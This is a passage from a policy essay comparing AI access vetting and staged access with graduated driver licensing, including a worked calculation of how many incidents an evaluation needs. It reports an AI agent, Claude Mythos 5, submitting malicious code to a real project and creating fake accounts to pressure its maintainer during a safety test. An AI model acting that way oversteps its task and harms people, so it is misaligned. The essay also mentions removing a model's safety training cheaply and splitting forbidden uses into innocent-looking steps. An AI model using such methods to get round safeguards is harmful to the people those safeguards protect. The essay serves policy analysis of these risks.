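"Moot" is still too strong, since a delay of several months helps if defenders use it to repair their software. The delay is also much longer than some of the restrictions. OpenAI, for example, opened GPT-5.6 to everyone after 13 days, long before an open-weight model was likely to catch up.

A few measures could partly control who uses open-weight models. According to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. A single home computer can hardly run it, so many users would have to rent machines, and the rental company could check who they were. The New York bill would treat a platform that hosts public AI code as the operator. Either measure would inconvenience a lone amateur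 more than a government or a well-funded criminal group, which can buy its own hardware.

A developer can also make the model less dangerous. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. This affects every user, vetted or not, but someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid an open model's safety training for less than $200 of computing. But restoring a lost skill may be harder than removing a model's refusals.

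The evidence has made at least one prominent writer on open models reconsider. In October, after a wave of serious software flaws became public, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. Lambert also thought the strain on emergency response teams suggested that the system was working, because more people were repairing software.

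### Harm that the user did not intend

An ordinary car goes where the driver steers it, but an AI agent can work for hours on its own and may do something its user neither asked for nor wanted. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and it had run the test with the model's cyber safeguards off. But the user was a government body whose job is to make AI safer, so any vetting program would have admitted it.

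An agent is therefore better compared to a self-driving car, whose safety depends mostly on its software and hardly at all on whether the passenger has a license. A user can still reduce the risk by checking what an agent is about to do. Toh and Jain's autonomy scale has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Toh and Jain would move a system toward the top tier once it can act for long periods without a person approving each step, even if its other scores were lower.

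Controlling users therefore cannot replace controlling the system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December 2026, would control the systems themselves by requiring independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and by banning the most dangerous ones.

### How many events an evaluation needs

Researchers can find out whether a driving rule works because crashes are common. Suppose they count crashes over equal periods before and after a rule takes effect. If the expected number in the first period is *n* and the rule reduces crashes by a proportion *d*, the second count should be lower by *dn*.

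If events happen independently, the variance of each count equals its expected value, so the variance of the difference is *n + (1 − d)n*, or *(2 − d)n*. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% threshold, *dn* must be at least 2.8 times the square root of that variance (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for *n* gives

*n = 2.8² × (2 − d) ÷ d²*

For a fall of 20%, *n* is 7.84 × 1.8 ÷ 0.04, or about 350.

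| Fall to detect | Events needed in the first period | Crashes in New Jersey drivers' first month alone | An event once a month | An event once a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 8 months | 124 years | 14,900 years |
| 20% | 353 | 2 months | 29 years | 3,500 years |
| 50% | 47 | 1 week | 4 years | 470 years |

*Length of the first period; the second must be equally long. New Jersey had about 8,500 new drivers a month from 2006 to 2009, who had about 200 crashes in their first month.*

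Even deaths are common enough to count nationally, since an average of 360 US drivers aged 15 to 20 died every two months in 2024. A catastrophe that AI makes possible might happen once a decade or never. If one had been happening every ten years on average and vetting stopped them completely, it would take 30 years without a catastrophe to reject the idea that vetting had no effect, because a gap that long would have a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) of happening without vetting. This calculation also assumes that the original rate is known, which it isn't.

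Carpenter (2024) makes a related point about proposals to approve AI models the way regulators approve medicines. Such approval depends on experiments, but the harms from AI are too uncertain for people to estimate their probabilities reliably.

Smaller harms, such as fraud or break-ins at individual companies, are frequent enough to count, but the calculation is too optimistic for them because it treats events as independent. A single software flaw can lead to thousands of break-ins in a week, so 350 break-ins may provide far less information than 350 crashes. The calculation also needs two periods in which little else changes, but OpenAI alone introduced at least three new general or cybersecurity models between April and July 2026.

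A company could instead test its vetting directly. The researchers in New Delhi sent actors to the agents to see what the agents would arrange, and an AI company could hire testers to apply with invented firms and false credentials. If 20 of 200 of these applications succeeded, the company would know that its vetting admits between 7% and 15% of such impostors. The test would take weeks instead of centuries, but it would not show how many attacks the program prevents.

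### Limits on the riskiest uses

The AI driver's license plan copied the exam from driver licensing, but the best-supported rule in graduated licensing is a limit on carrying several young passengers late at night. Regulators can apply that limit without predicting which drivers are dangerous, and it does not restrict most driving.

An AI company could copy this by giving new users nearly everything from the start and withholding a short list of risky combinations. A new user's agent might, for example, need a person's approval before acting on someone else's computer system, or be barred from running in hundreds of copies at once. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper suggests a similar limit on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the user's own data. The user would submit the data, and the company's staff would run the training and test the result before handing the model over.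 Professionals who need the restricted uses immediately could apply through programs like the existing ones for cybersecurity.

AI companies already have some of the mechanisms for graduated access. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists six usage tiers at OpenAI, from free use to a level that requires $1,000 in payments. Payment is weak evidence of good conduct, so tiers meant for safety would have to depend on time and a clean record, as graduated licensing does.

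Such a limit should work best against carelessness and badly behaved agents, because it reduces exposure whatever the user intends. It would do less against a patient attacker, who could wait 90 days or buy an old account. The New South Wales passenger limit relied on most young drivers obeying it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can enforce limits automatically. But automatic enforcement works only when the provider's software detects a forbidden use, and an attacker can disguise that use by splitting it into steps that look innocent.

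Staged access would be fairly easy to evaluate, unlike most forms of vetting. A company could randomly assign new accounts to a restricted stage of 30 or 90 days and count confirmed incidents in each group over the same months. If one in 1,000 accounts in the 30-day group had an incident, about 350,000 accounts in each group would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in the 90-day group. New models and changes in the news would not bias the comparison, because random assignment means they would affect both groups alike.

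### Privacy, favoritism and exclusion

A licensing agency knows who may drive but normally keeps no record of where they go. An AI company that checks identities and keeps logs knows who asked about an illness, a divorce or a plan to report an employer. Governments could demand those records, and people who expect that may stop asking about such things. The usual reply is to ask for identification only for a few dangerous capabilities, and Toh and Jain would allow anonymous use of their lowest tier. An independent issuer could also hold the user's name and give the company only a number, much as most people who see a license plate can't tell whose it is. A court could then order the issuer to reveal the name. These measures protect most users, but in the risky fields, deleting logs sooner still protects attackers as well as honest researchers.

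The fear of favoritism is stronger when access is valuable and scarce. One person's driver license does not make another's worth less, so drivers have little reason to keep others off the road. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is more like a broadcasting license, because a security firm gains an advantage if it has access and its rivals do not. The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those safeguards would constrain officials, but a company that turns away a user on its own would need published criteria and an outside appeal to be as accountable as a licensing agency.

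American law may give excluded users less protection than drivers have. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment would not rule out licensing AI models, but that due process requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in one. That protection would apply to developers, while a customer whom a private company turns down would usually have to rely on the contract.

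Exclusion can also make people less safe. Vetting favors applicants with credentials, a registered company and time for paperwork, so it may turn away a volunteer who maintains widely used software, or a small hospital in a country that Anthropic or the US government distrusts. TIME's article predicted such barriers and a less diverse group of users. Toh and Jain hope that a broad middle tier will limit the damage, but admit that restricting the best systems concentrates capability in fewer hands. Companies can also share a system's results without letting customers control it, as Anthropic does when it scans customers' code with Mythos 5. That would help the hospital repair its systems, but the hospital would still depend on a company abroad to decide what to scan and when.
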